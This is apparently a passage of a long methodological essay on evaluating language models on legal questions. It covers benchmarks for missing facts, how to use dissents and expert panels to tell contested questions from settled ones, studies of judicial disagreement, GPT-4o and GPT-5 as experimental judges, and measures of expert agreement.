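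In one example, a driver caught speeding on an expressway wants to know the likely penalty. The penalty depends on the type of vehicle, the speed and the driver's existing demerit points, so a model that names one straight away may be wrong, even if the answer sounds confident.

The complete twins matter because a model that always asked a question would score well on incomplete scenarios alone. Without web search, the 19 models asked nothing in about 39 per cent of the scenarios with missing facts, and asked needless questions in about 28 per cent of the complete ones. They were about twice as likely to ask when facts were missing, so they do detect gaps, but not reliably. On average, their questions covered only 39 per cent of the missing facts that the legal experts considered relevant.

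Three LLM judges graded the responses against 12,546 criteria written by experts. The criteria cover spotting the issue, recalling the rule, applying it and reaching the right conclusion. Without web search, the best model met 69.8 per cent of the mandatory criteria and the average was 53.8. With search, those figures rose to 77.8 and 63.0. Even when models could search the web and asked about every missing fact, they reached the correct conclusion in only 55.6 per cent of trials, reached a wrong one in 32.1 per cent and gave none in the rest. Much of the difficulty was probably in recalling the law, since models with search met only 56.5 per cent of the criteria for recalling rules. Evaluators should therefore score whether a model asks for missing facts separately from whether its answer is correct.

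SG-LegalClarify assumes that each question has one correct outcome once all the facts are known. It tests whether a model notices a missing fact, but not whether the model can tell a missing fact from unsettled law. In the scooter case, a model that asks the rider for more details whenever it is unsure would be no help, because no detail about his scooter would settle what the motorbike ruling means.

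*LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese civil-law consultations, separates the decision to ask questions from the ability to ask useful ones. Its original prompt let models predict a verdict without asking anything, so the test of ability used a changed prompt that required a question. Claude Opus 5 did best, yet it asked no valid question in two rounds in 25.83 per cent of consultations. A valid question had to be relevant to the point at issue and answerable from the recorded facts. The second condition may have excluded a few sensible questions, but the standard was still lenient.

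Clients can also obscure missing facts by using a legal term loosely. *PLawBench* (2026), which tests models on legal consultations that deliberately omit facts, gives the example of people who say they were "defrauded" when the legal elements of fraud are absent. A model that accepts the term at face value will not ask what the other party did.

Whoever writes these items has to avoid giving the gap away and make sure that it is real. In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) built 1,915 items from Canadian federal legislation, 334 of which leave out a crucial fact. They didn't tell the model that wrote the reference answers which items these were. A different model then audited a sample and flagged any item whose stated facts decided the outcome. Both precautions are worth copying, but with lawyers doing the audit. In *GRACE*, models wrote the questions, answered them and checked the answers,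 and unaudited items stayed in the data set.

### What a dissent is worth

Few evaluators can put every candidate question to twelve lawyers, so many look for signs of disagreement in court records. The most common sign is a split decision, an appellate judgment with at least one dissent. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, one of two studies that build test sets from such decisions, argues that appellate judges are competent experts who want to give the best answer, so a dissent means that such experts disagreed. The judges also worked from the same record and heard the same arguments, and each side usually gave written reasons, so a missed statute is much less likely to explain their disagreement than it would be in a quick survey.

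Some dissents are stronger evidence than others that a question is contested. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* covers 17,604 pairings of a case with an article of the European Convention on Human Rights, and the judges split on only about 7 per cent of them. In about 60 per cent of the split votes in the court's seven-judge chambers, a single judge disagreed with the other six. A lone dissenter may have an eccentric view, so an evaluator should record the margin of the vote, not just whether anyone dissented.

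Politics affects dissents too. *Electoral Cycles among US Courts of Appeals Judges* (Berdejó and Chen, 2017) found that the rate of dissent rises from 6 per cent to nearly 12 just before a presidential election. An earlier version of the study, *Priming Ideology?*, found that changes in the cases don't explain the rise. *Priming ideology II* (Chen, 2025) reports that dissents before elections occur in more marginal cases and rely more on procedural arguments. Judges may be airing doubts they would normally keep to themselves, or looking for things to disagree about. A politically motivated dissent can still be legally defensible, so the evaluator has to read it to judge whether it is.

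Disagreement among judges at the European Court of Human Rights seems to be related more to the parties than to new points of law. Xu and colleagues measured how evenly the judges' votes divided, with higher scores meaning more disagreement. Cases against states with a strong democratic reputation averaged 0.51, compared with 0.48 for cases against other states, a small but statistically significant difference. Cases with vulnerable applicants scored 0.62, compared with 0.50 for other cases, though the reported test statistic is too small for the reported significance level. "Key cases", which often raise new legal issues, showed slightly less disagreement than the rest. But the court selects key cases after deciding them and may prefer ones on which the judges agreed.

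Unanimous decisions are just as hard to interpret. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2011), in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, describe "dissent aversion", which leads a judge who disagrees with the majority to stay silent. A dissent takes effort to write, annoys colleagues who have to answer it, and is rarely cited by other courts. Majority opinions in the US courts of appeals run about 20 per cent longer when there is a dissent. Dissents appeared in 62 per cent of the Supreme Court cases they studied but in only 2.6 per cent of courts of appeals cases, or 7.8 per cent counting only published opinions. Dissent aversion can't explain all of that gap, because the Supreme Court takes cases that the ordinary legal materials often don't settle, and nine judges have more chances to disagree than three.

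Direct evidence also shows that judges change their votes. A study cited by Epstein and colleagues found that at least one justice switched between the private vote and the published decision in 36.6 per cent of cases from the Supreme Court's 1969 to 1985 terms. Justice White joined the majority 22.5 per cent of the time when he had first voted against it, but left it only 3.3 per cent of the time when he had first voted with it. Some of those switches were no doubt honest changes of mind. But *The Norm of Consensus on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Epstein, Segal and Spaeth, 2001) found the same pattern in the docket books of Morrison Waite, chief justice from 1874 to 1888. Justices who had disagreed in private then issued unanimous decisions. So an evaluator shouldn't use unanimous decisions as her source of clear questions. In much of continental Europe, she also can't use dissents to identify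 contested questions, because judges there almost never publish them, according to an article from the Hoover Institution.

Appeals are also an unrepresentative sample of legal questions. People appeal only when they think it is worth the money, and courts often send routine cases elsewhere. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, gives cases under well-established law to committees of three judges. A test set of split appeals therefore leaves out most of what clients ask lawyers, including many contested questions that were never worth litigating.

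A good split decision can become a bad test item when someone summarises it. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* uses summaries that OpenAI's o1 model wrote after reading every opinion in the case, majority and dissent. Such a summary may adopt the winning judges' account of the facts, or omit a fact on which the dissent relied. The second error turns a contested question into one with a missing fact. A simple check is to give lawyers only the facts and ask them to guess who won. If they guess correctly much more often than the original vote would suggest, the summary probably favours the winning side. A lawyer should also compare the summary with the dissent.

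If the tested model's training data included the judgment, "the appeal fails" could be recall rather than reasoning. Using recent decisions reduces this risk, but only until newer models are trained on them. The English and Irish cases in that study were the latest split decisions available before October 2025, so the training data of a model released since then may include them. The evaluator can ask the model to name the case from the facts and drop any item it identifies. This check will miss some cases, because training on a judgment may bias a model towards its result even when the model can't name the case.

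### Conflicts between courts, reversals and split panels

A conflict between courts of equal rank is usually better evidence of unsettled law than a dissent, because both answers are rulings of a court, while a dissent is the view of judges who were outvoted. The evaluator still has to check that both courts were interpreting the same wording and that no higher court has since chosen between them. She also has to specify where the dispute arose. If the rider's park is in the area covered by the appeal court that treats scooters as vehicles, the town's court must follow that ruling and the question is settled. If the item leaves out the park's location, it lacks a fact needed to tell whether the question is settled.

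Conflicts between courts rarely reveal contested applications of a vague standard. One court may find that a scooter near a playground disturbed people unreasonably, and another that a scooter near a pond did not, without contradicting each other. An evaluator who collects only these conflicts will find many disputed rules but hardly any questions of judgment about how to apply a standard.

Reversal on appeal is the weakest sign that a question is contested, because appeals exist partly to correct plain mistakes. An upheld decision doesn't show that the question was clear either, since appeal courts often defer to the trial judge on questions of fact or discretion and may uphold a ruling they wouldn't have made. In a random sample of 5 per cent of US appeals court cases from 1925 to 2002, Berdejó and Chen also found that reversals of trial courts rose by 20 per cent just before presidential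 elections. A reversal is worth using only if a lawyer has read both judgments and thinks the reversed one was defensible.

Disagreement within a panel of experts comes closest to the definition of a contested question. The evaluator can choose the questions, and panelists are under less pressure to agree than judges who work together for years. But panelists spend far less time on a case than judges do and don't receive briefs from both sides, so they are more likely to miss something. It makes sense to find candidate questions in court records and then confirm them with a panel.

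### Catching false contestedness

A question is falsely contested when experts disagree only because some of them lack a fact or an authority. *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu et al., 2023) gives some idea of how easily this happens. Two human-rights lawyers read the facts of 40 European cases and highlighted the words that made them expect a violation, or no violation, of each article at issue. Their chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

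Much of the disagreement seems to have come from how the researchers described the cases. Agreement averaged 0.086 on allegations missing from the court's database, most of them secondary, and 0.278 on the rest. It was also lower on the article covering the right to a fair trial, which has many parts. The lawyers said nobody had told them which allegations were the main ones or which part of the article was at issue. Surprisingly, they agreed more on cases where the judges had split (0.344 against 0.218), possibly because later rulings had settled the law by the time the lawyers read them. These findings are tentative because they rest on two lawyers and 76 pairings of case and article. They also cover only agreement about which facts matter, and the lawyers sometimes chose the same facts but predicted different results.

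To check whether a question is really contested, an evaluator can ask each expert to write down independently her conclusion, her reasons, the authorities she relied on and any facts she assumed. The evaluator then looks for authorities that only some experts cite and for factual assumptions that differ. If she finds any, she sends the missing authority to everyone or specifies which facts to assume, and asks all the experts to answer again.

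Suppose that two of the seven lawyers who would uphold the scooter fine cite a county regulation that defines "vehicle" in every town's rules to include any machine with a motor. (The regulation and the numbers that follow are invented.) Nobody else mentions it. Once all twelve have read it, eleven uphold the fine and the twelfth can't explain why the regulation wouldn't apply. The question was settled but difficult, and "fine upheld" is a fair gold label. Or suppose the lawyers' reasons show that the five who would quash the fine assumed the scooter was a prescribed mobility aid, which the ban exempts, while the seven assumed there was no prescription. The evaluator writes two versions of the question, one with a prescription and one without. If all twelve quash the fine in the first and uphold it in the second, the original question was unclear because it left out a fact. If they still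 split six to six after reading the same law and the same facts, the question is probably contested.

If ten lawyers agree after the second round and two don't, someone has to read what the two wrote to decide whether the question is contested. The count alone doesn't show whether they made a plain mistake or have a respectable argument that the others rejected.

The second round can also create false agreement. Lawyers may conform for the same reasons that judges drop their dissents. The evaluator should keep the first answers, avoid telling anyone how the others voted, and ask each person who switches to explain what the new material changed. She could also send a few of the lawyers an irrelevant authority instead of the new regulation. If they switch as often as the others, the regulation isn't what changed people's minds.

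## Finding out how much judges and lawyers disagree

A seven-to-five split among lawyers could be alarming or ordinary, depending on how often qualified people reach different results in the same case. Researchers have studied this far more in judges than in practising lawyers. The most direct method is to give many judges the same file and compare their decisions. Judges rarely have time for that, so other researchers use court records. Each case in those records usually has only one judge, so the researchers have to infer what another judge would have decided.

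### Fifty judges with the same files

In 1974 the federal trial judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ran an experiment on themselves. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) describes how 50 judges received five presentence reports a week for six weeks. Probation officers write these reports about convicted defendants. The first twenty were real, with the names and dates changed, and the organisers picked them to resemble the courts' usual work. No judge received a report on a defendant he had sentenced.

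The sentences varied widely. One judge gave a union official three years in prison for extortionate lending and tax offences, and another gave him twenty years and a $65,000 fine. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison. In 12 of those 16, the remaining judges still disagreed after Partridge and Eldridge set aside the five harshest and five mildest sentences.

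Counting the cases without unanimity can mislead, because one dissenter among 45 judges is enough to put a case in the count. A more informative measure is how often two judges drawn at random would disagree. If *a* judges choose one result and *b* choose the other, then *a* × *b* pairs disagree, out of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, where *n* is the number of judges. In the case of a butcher who possessed counterfeit banknotes, 23 judges chose prison and 25 did not, so 575 of the 1,128 pairs disagree, or 51 per cent, which is nearly the maximum for 48 judges. In the invented scooter case, 35 of the 66 pairs of lawyers disagree, or 53 per cent. Across all twenty real files, an average of about 29 per cent of pairs disagree on whether to impose prison, based on the sentences listed in the study's appendix.

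Little of this disagreement comes from some judges being consistently harsher than others. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the judges by severity in thirteen of the cases. Of the 29 judges whose average rank was near the middle, 26 were among the ten harshest in at least one case and among the ten mildest in at least one other. One judge gave the second-harshest sentence in one case and the mildest in another. Experience on the bench didn't bring judges closer together. An evaluator therefore can't assume that adjusting for each lawyer's strictness will remove most of the disagreement on a panel.

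The judges also received ten files in two versions that differed in a single feature, such as whether the defendant had pleaded guilty. They disagreed about some of these features. When asked whether they would have given a fraudulent doctor a lighter sentence if he had pleaded guilty instead of going to trial, 24 said they would have kept the sentence the same and 19 said they would have reduced it. But resolving this disagreement would hardly have narrowed the range of sentences, because they were about as spread out whether he pleaded guilty or went to trial.

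In another of these cases, involving a drug addict, 20 of the 47 judges who responded wanted more information before sentencing. Partridge and Eldridge left such responses out of the rankings. An evaluator should keep them, because they may be the first sign that a question leaves out a fact needed to answer it.

No real defendant went to prison because of the experiment, so the judges may have taken less care than usual. Partridge and Eldridge doubted this mattered much, since experienced judges sentencing for familiar crimes disagreed about as much as the rest. They also thought giving the judges identical files probably reduced disagreement, because in practice probation officers describe similar defendants differently.

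The study is weaker evidence of disagreement over law, because the judges could agree on every legal point and still choose very different sentences. Federal statutes at the time set maximum sentences and left most of the rest to the judge, so three years and twenty years were both lawful sentences for the union official.

### Judges with the same appeal

Two later experiments came closer to testing legal reasoning. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges a real appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal, with invented briefs on one easily understood legal issue. The judges had 55 minutes. The researchers varied a weak precedent and described the defendant as either sympathetic or unsympathetic in legally irrelevant ways. Spamann and Klöhn counted 32 judges, but later papers on the experiment give 31.

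Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, whereas judges affirmed the trial court's decision at rates 45 percentage points apart for the two defendants. With about eight judges for each combination of precedent and defendant, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent, but the difference between defendants is harder to attribute to the small sample.

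The experiment tested what influences judges, not how often they disagree, but the 45-point gap implies a good deal of disagreement among judges who read about the same man. Suppose every judge had affirmed for one defendant and 55 per cent had affirmed for the other. Two judges drawn at random from the first group would never disagree, and two from the second would disagree about half the time, so the average for the two groups would be about a quarter. That is the lowest average possible for two rates 45 points apart.

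None of this appeared in the judges' written reasons, which discussed the precedent and policy but not the defendant's character. An evaluator who asks lawyers for their reasons may therefore not learn why they disagree. In the scooter case, some of the five who would quash the fine may be influenced by the rider's bad knee but write only about prams and motorbikes. To check, the evaluator could give half the lawyers a version in which the rider is a healthy teenager. If many more of that half uphold the fine, the knee was affecting the result, and she then has to decide whether the law allows it to.

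*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compares 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools in the same experiment. The students followed the precedent rather than their sympathies, while the judges did the opposite. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger version in which 299 judges from seven countries, including France, India and China, decided the appeal and set a sentence. Each judge had a precedent that was against the defendant, in his favour or strongly in his favour. Precedent again had no effect, and judges in common-law countries, where earlier decisions are supposed to bind, did not differ from judges in civil-law countries in this respect.

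Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car-accident case. Both parties lived in the same state, but the accident happened in another. The two states were Kansas and Nebraska, only one of which capped damages, and the judges had to choose which state's law applied. Judges sitting in Wyoming had a rule, which was to apply the law of the place of the accident. Judges sitting in South Dakota had a standard, which was to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. In this case, that was supposed to be the state where both parties lived. Klerman and Spamann also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

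Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. Sympathy had no detectable effect this time, so the war-crimes result may not carry over to ordinary disputes. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) published on a conflict-of-laws blog, they add that decisions were less predictable than they had expected, even under the clear rule. Judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident, as the older rule would have required. In an earlier version of the paper, they also note that many judges awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap.

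The experiment is better evidence for an evaluator than the sentencing study is. The choice between Kansas and Nebraska law is a question of law, unlike the choice of a prison term, and these judges had agreed facts and the relevant authorities in front of them. But the experiment covers one dispute and divides 61 judges among eight versions.

### When each case has only one judge

Court records contain far more decisions than any experiment, but a judge who grants asylum more often than a colleague may have stronger cases. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, dealt with this by comparing American asylum decisions within courts that assign most cases at random. It found large differences between judges whose cases should have been similar.

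*Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman, 2014) works out what differences in judges' grant rates can and can't show about how often they disagree. Suppose one judge grants asylum in 30 per cent of cases and another in 70 per cent of comparable cases. If both decided the same 100 cases, then even if the second judge granted all 30 applications that the first granted, she would also grant 40 that he refused, so they would disagree in at least 40 per cent of cases.

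That is only the minimum. The 30 cases he grants could be exactly the 30 she refuses, and then they would disagree about all 100. If the two judges' grant rates are *p* and *q*, the share of cases they would decide differently lies between |*p* − *q*| and the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*. If both judges grant half their cases, for example, that share could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

Fischman tests the bound on two Supreme Court justices who voted in the same cases. Between 2000 and 2009, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29 per cent of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62 per cent. From those rates alone, they must have disagreed in between 33 and 91 per cent of cases. They actually disagreed in 41 per cent. The minimum was fairly close here, but it equals the true rate only if one of the two judges is never more generous than the other. Most of the Second Circuit's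 sentencing judges were harsh in some cases and mild in others, so differences between their average rates would understate how often they disagreed.

Fischman also applies the method to 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in the New York immigration court in 2003. Among judges with at least 50 of these cases, grant rates ranged from 2 to 89 per cent and were spread fairly evenly across that range. If each claim had gone to a different judge, between 28.8 and 51.7 per cent of the results would have changed, before allowing for sampling error. He counted claims that applicants abandoned or withdrew as refusals. Leaving them out would have distorted the comparison, because applicants were more likely to give up when they drew a judge who rarely granted asylum.

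An evaluator can avoid most of this by having several lawyers answer every item. But if she saves money by dividing a thousand items among ten lawyers, with only one lawyer answering each, she has the same problem as someone reading the asylum records, because similar rates of "fine upheld" would not show that the lawyers agree. Fischman suggests narrowing the range by asking judges about a shared sample of cases, as Partridge and Eldridge did. An evaluator could similarly have all ten lawyers answer the same hundred items.

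### Inconsistency, indeterminacy and error

Even an exact rate of disagreement doesn't show how many decisions are wrong. Fischman distinguishes inconsistency, indeterminacy and error. Inconsistency is the chance that two judges would decide a randomly chosen case differently. Indeterminacy is the share of cases in which the law doesn't require a unique result. Error is the share of decisions that conflict with a result the law does require.

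Inconsistency can rise while errors fall. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who are perfectly consistent because they decide every case wrongly and in the same way. If a third judge joins and decides every case correctly, the court becomes less consistent but makes fewer errors. An evaluator who measured only agreement would prefer the original court.

Nobody can measure indeterminacy or error separately without taking a view of what the law requires, but grant rates limit the possible combinations of the two. Fischman imagines a court of seven judges who decide for the claimant in 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50 and 60 per cent of comparable cases. Suppose first that every case has a right answer, as Dworkin believed nearly all do. If claimants deserve to win in 30 per cent of cases, the judge who finds for them in 10 per cent must be wrong in at least 20 per cent of cases, and the judge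 at 60 per cent in at least 30 per cent. The seven judges' minimum error rates average 12.9 per cent. Any other correct rate gives a higher average, because 30 per cent is the median of the judges' grant rates.

Suppose instead that no judge ever makes a mistake. The judges at 10 and 60 per cent would decide at least half of all cases differently from each other, so the law must leave at least half of them open.

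For the New York asylum claims, the same reasoning shows that if every case had one right answer, judges decided at least 20 per cent of them wrongly. If a fifth of the cases were indeterminate, the minimum error rate falls to 10 per cent. The judges could have made no errors only if at least 84 per cent of the cases were indeterminate. Dworkin and an outright sceptic could accept all of these figures and still disagree about how many cases were indeterminate and how many were wrongly decided.

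If the scooter case has a right answer, at least five of the twelve lawyers are wrong, but the law may leave the question open, in which case perhaps none are. Asking another hundred lawyers wouldn't show whether there is a right answer.

Fischman mentions one helpful assumption, that when nearly all judges would decide a case the same way, their answer is correct. A positivist has some reason to accept this, since positivists think the law depends partly on what officials agree about. But the assumption doesn't help when judges are split seven to five.

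### What dissent rates leave out

Appeal court judges appear to disagree much less often than sentencing or asylum judges. However, the dissent rates that Epstein, Landes and Posner found in the US federal courts of appeals aren't directly comparable with the chance that two judges disagree, because panels there normally have three judges. When three judges split over two possible results, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the share of pairs that disagree is two-thirds of the share of panels that split. Even the 7.8 per cent dissent rate for published opinions therefore means that any two judges on a panel openly disagreed in only about 5 per cent of cases.

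If appeal judges disagreed at Fischman's minimum rate for the asylum judges, about 43 per cent of their panels would split. The two kinds of work differ too much to treat that figure as a prediction. Still, part of the gap between it and the actual rate of split panels surely comes from dissent aversion and, as Fischman notes, from deliberation, which makes the judges' votes less than independent.

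Dissent rates also measure only disagreement about the result. Three judges might all quash the scooter fine, one because the scooter is slow, one because it wasn't built for the road and one because courts should read doubtful offences in favour of the accused. The dissent rate would be zero, although the three reasons lead to different results for the next machine someone rides into the park. On the Supreme Court, where open dissent is normal, Thomas and Ginsburg voted differently in 41 per cent of cases, even after hearing the same arguments and discussing them with the same colleagues.

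An evaluator who takes a low dissent rate as the normal level of disagreement will expect lawyers who answer alone to agree more than they do. She may then conclude that a reasonable panel is unreliable, or that a model which often disagrees with the panel is making mistakes.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5 as judges

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago repeated both judge experiments with language models. In *Judge AI* (2025), they gave the war-crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected its decisions and the defendant's character did not, so it behaved like the law students and unlike the judges.

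*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, describes how the two tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and also told it explicitly to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

*Silicon Formalism* (2026), by Posner and Saran, uses the choice-of-law case and reports that GPT-5 followed the law in every case, while the human judges did so in 52 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. Both models now have successors, so these scores don't show the limit of what current models can do.

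Very different groups of judges could have produced the 52 per cent, so it isn't a reliable measure of how well judges know the law. The experiment offered two possible answers and varied which one was correct. Judges who tossed a coin would score about 50 per cent. So would judges who always applied the law of the place of the accident, because they would be right under Wyoming's rule and wrong under South Dakota's standard. Judges who always chose the law without a cap on damages, out of concern for the injured plaintiff, would also score about 50 per cent. Klerman and Spamann found signs of the second and third patterns, neither of which involves guessing.

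The figure also depends on what counts as an error. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, as the original experiment did, so that they can compare the models with the judges. They concede that this may be unfair where the law is a standard, because a judge who departs from the expected result may only be using the discretion that a standard allows. The "most significant relationship" standard, for example, doesn't specify how much weight the place of the accident deserves against the parties' home. A judge who gives the place of the accident more weight than the textbooks do may have a defensible view. GPT-5's 100 per cent score in the half of the experiment that used this standard therefore means that it always reached the expected answer, which may not be the only defensible one.

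The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and they still made errors under the rule. That rule selects the law of the place of the accident, which leaves very little room for discretion once the location of the collision is known. Discretion therefore can't easily explain those errors, and GPT-5's advantage under the rule is real, at least in this one dispute.

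Posner himself doubts that such consistency makes a better judge. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He argued that models learn from published opinions, which give the official version of how judges decide cases and leave out much of what influences them. The written reasons in the war-crimes experiment support this argument. But they don't show that the judges' sympathies improved their decisions, and an unsympathetic defendant might reasonably prefer to be judged by GPT-4o.

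A perfect record on this dispute, like a high score on LegalBench, is little evidence of how a model would handle the scooter case. If every copy of a model reached the same result in the scooter case, that would be evidence that the model is consistent but not that it is correct, since Fischman's two judges who are always wrong are also consistent.

### What an evaluation can borrow

The percentages themselves don't transfer well. Asylum judges often have to decide whether they believe an applicant's account of persecution, and two judges who agree on every point of law can still disagree about that. Fischman therefore counts mistakes of fact as well as law in his error rates. In sentencing, judges also exercise discretion. Lawyers who answer a written question with agreed facts have fewer reasons to disagree, so 29 per cent may be too high an estimate for them. But an evaluator who deliberately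 collects contested questions should expect more disagreement than judges show on a normal mix of cases.

Even that normal mixture of cases is selective. Fischman points out that parties may settle their strongest and weakest cases, leaving the courts with those that could go either way. Judges may therefore disagree much more about litigated cases than lawyers do about the everyday questions that clients ask. All these figures also concern results, whereas lawyers who grade AI answers and examiners who mark essays agree or disagree about quality.

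The designs of these studies are more useful than their numbers. An evaluator can vary a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. She can also report how often pairs of lawyers disagree on each item, which would distinguish a panel split 44 to 1 from one split 23 to 25, though neither is unanimous.

The war-crimes experiments also show how much depends on who is on the panel. GPT-4o's pattern of decisions would have looked normal if the evaluator had used law students as her experts, but strange if she had used federal judges. Law professors would have predicted the judges' decisions poorly, because they expected the precedent to matter more than it did. Practising lawyers might behave like any of these groups or none of them, so an evaluator who wants to know how trial judges would treat the rider can't rely on whichever experts are easiest to recruit.

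## Collecting expert answers and computing an agreement baseline

An agreement baseline is how often qualified people agree with one another on the same questions. Without one, an evaluator can't tell whether a model that agrees with lawyers 60 per cent of the time is doing badly or agreeing as often as another lawyer would. Agreement rates from sentencing or asylum courts are a poor substitute, so the evaluator has to collect answers herself.

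### Choosing the lawyers

*Where law meets data* (Ovádek, Schroeder and Zglinski, 2025), a guide to turning legal experts' judgments into data, gives an imaginary example of how much the choice of experts matters. Researchers in Florence assess whether certain actions by EU member states infringe the Union's powers in external affairs. They largely agree with one another and find that 60 per cent do. A group of Danish law professors follows the same instructions with the same material and finds that only about 10 per cent do. Each group is consistent, but the two hold different beliefs about European integration, which the agreement within either group could not have revealed.

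The evaluator should therefore decide which population of lawyers to represent before recruiting anyone. For the scooter case, the lawyers should be qualified in the town's jurisdiction, because a lawyer from elsewhere may assume a different rule about doubtful offences. They should handle minor criminal cases or local regulation, since a mergers specialist would partly be guessing. Recruiting similar numbers of prosecutors and defence lawyers would be sensible. Whether to include academics depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Practitioners probably know better than academics what the local judges will accept, which matters if the model will advise people like the rider.

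Interpretive leanings are harder to observe. She could ask every lawyer, after the main questions, whether the rule bans Fuller's truck on its pedestal, and treat those who say yes as giving more weight to wording than to purpose. Suppose that 80 per cent of the wording-first lawyers would uphold the scooter fine, but only 30 per cent of the purpose-first lawyers would (these figures are invented). A panel of nine wording-first and three purpose-first lawyers would produce about eight votes to uphold, while a panel with those numbers reversed would produce about five. The majority answer would then depend on whom she recruited, so she should report the results for each group as well as for the whole panel.

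Ovádek and colleagues suggest limiting the influence of personal beliefs by making the instructions more specific, for example by stating the legal standard the experts should apply. This is good advice for someone recording what a court did, but on a contested question it may remove the disagreement the evaluator wants to measure. Telling the lawyers that purpose prevails would decide much of the scooter case for them. The evaluator should specify the facts, the date of the law and the lawyers' role, and leave the interpretation to them.

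### Two questions for each lawyer

Each lawyer should answer alone and give reasons. On the form, lawyers should first commit to an answer on which side ought to win, and then be asked whether a decision for the other side would be defensible.

The first question produces only the seven-to-five split. Suppose that six of the seven lawyers who would uphold the fine say that quashing it is defensible, and four of the five who would quash it say the same about upholding it. (These numbers and the next are invented.) If we assume that each lawyer also accepts the result they prefer, eleven of the twelve accept each result. This is a close call, because the lawyers prefer different results but few consider the other result indefensible.

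Now suppose that only one lawyer on each side finds the opposite result defensible. The vote is still seven to five, but ten of the twelve think the other side is wrong. This is a firm split, and the evaluator should go back to the lawyers' reasons, because one group may know of an authority that the other has missed, or the two may hold different theories of interpretation. If they have read the same law and still disagree, she has no neutral ground for failing either result. But an answer that calls the case a toss-up would misdescribe how most of these lawyers see it.

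The second question is useful even when the panel is unanimous. If all twelve experts would uphold the fine but nine think quashing it is defensible, an answer that quashes it should get some credit, whereas grading against an answer key would give it none.

"Defensible" needs a definition, since some lawyers will apply it to any position a client might pay them to argue. The evaluator could ask on the form, "Could a competent judge who knew these facts and authorities reach this result without making a plain mistake?" The evaluator should also mix in some settled questions, such as the sale of Alice's bike. A lawyer who calls applying the common law there defensible is using too low a standard. The form also needs an option for "I would need another fact", which many of the Second Circuit's sentencing judges wanted in one case.

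It is also worth asking lawyers a few questions twice, some weeks apart, because knowing how often they disagree with themselves helps an evaluator judge how much disagreement to expect between them. In *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, Van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy (2024) had eight law students label features of 200 provisions, such as obligations and exceptions, and then label 20 of them again. One student's two attempts at marking if-then rules agreed no better than chance, although that student had agreed well with two colleagues the first time. Van Dijck and colleagues conclude that the students saw more than one answer as justified. That is plausible, but 20 provisions is a small sample, and the student may have been tired by the second round.

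### Four measures of agreement

The simplest measure is raw pairwise agreement, the chance that two randomly chosen experts give the same answer. It is the reverse of the disagreement rate for the sentencing judges. With *a* lawyers on one side, *b* on the other and *n* in total,

pairwise agreement = 1 − 2*ab* ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)].

In the scooter case, 31 of the 66 pairs agree, or 47 per cent. For a set of questions, the evaluator averages this percentage across the questions.

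A second measure is how often a lawyer agrees with the majority of the others. The evaluator removes one lawyer, finds the majority view among the remaining eleven, checks whether the removed lawyer shares it, and repeats this for each lawyer. The remaining majority always favours upholding the fine, by six to five when she removes one of the seven lawyers who would uphold it and by seven to four when she removes one of the other five. Only the seven therefore agree with the majority of the others, so the result is 7 out of 12, or 58 per cent.

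| Split among twelve lawyers | Two random lawyers agree | A lawyer matches the majority of the other eleven |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 11 to 1 | 83% | 92% |
| 9 to 3 | 59% | 75% |
| 7 to 5 | 47% | 58% |
| 6 to 6 | 45% | 0% |

The last row contains a zero because, when the panel splits evenly, each lawyer's eleven colleagues are six to five against her. A single changed vote can therefore move this measure from 58 per cent to zero, while pairwise agreement hardly changes. This makes the measure a bad one to use alone on close questions.

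Neither measure allows for agreement by luck. Two people tossing coins agree half the time, and two people who nearly always say "no" agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure for two graders, deals with this by comparing the agreement they reached with what they would have reached if each had answered independently at her usual rate:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the observed share of items on which they agree and *P*ₑ is the expected share. If the two say "yes" at rates *p* and *q*, then *P*ₑ = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

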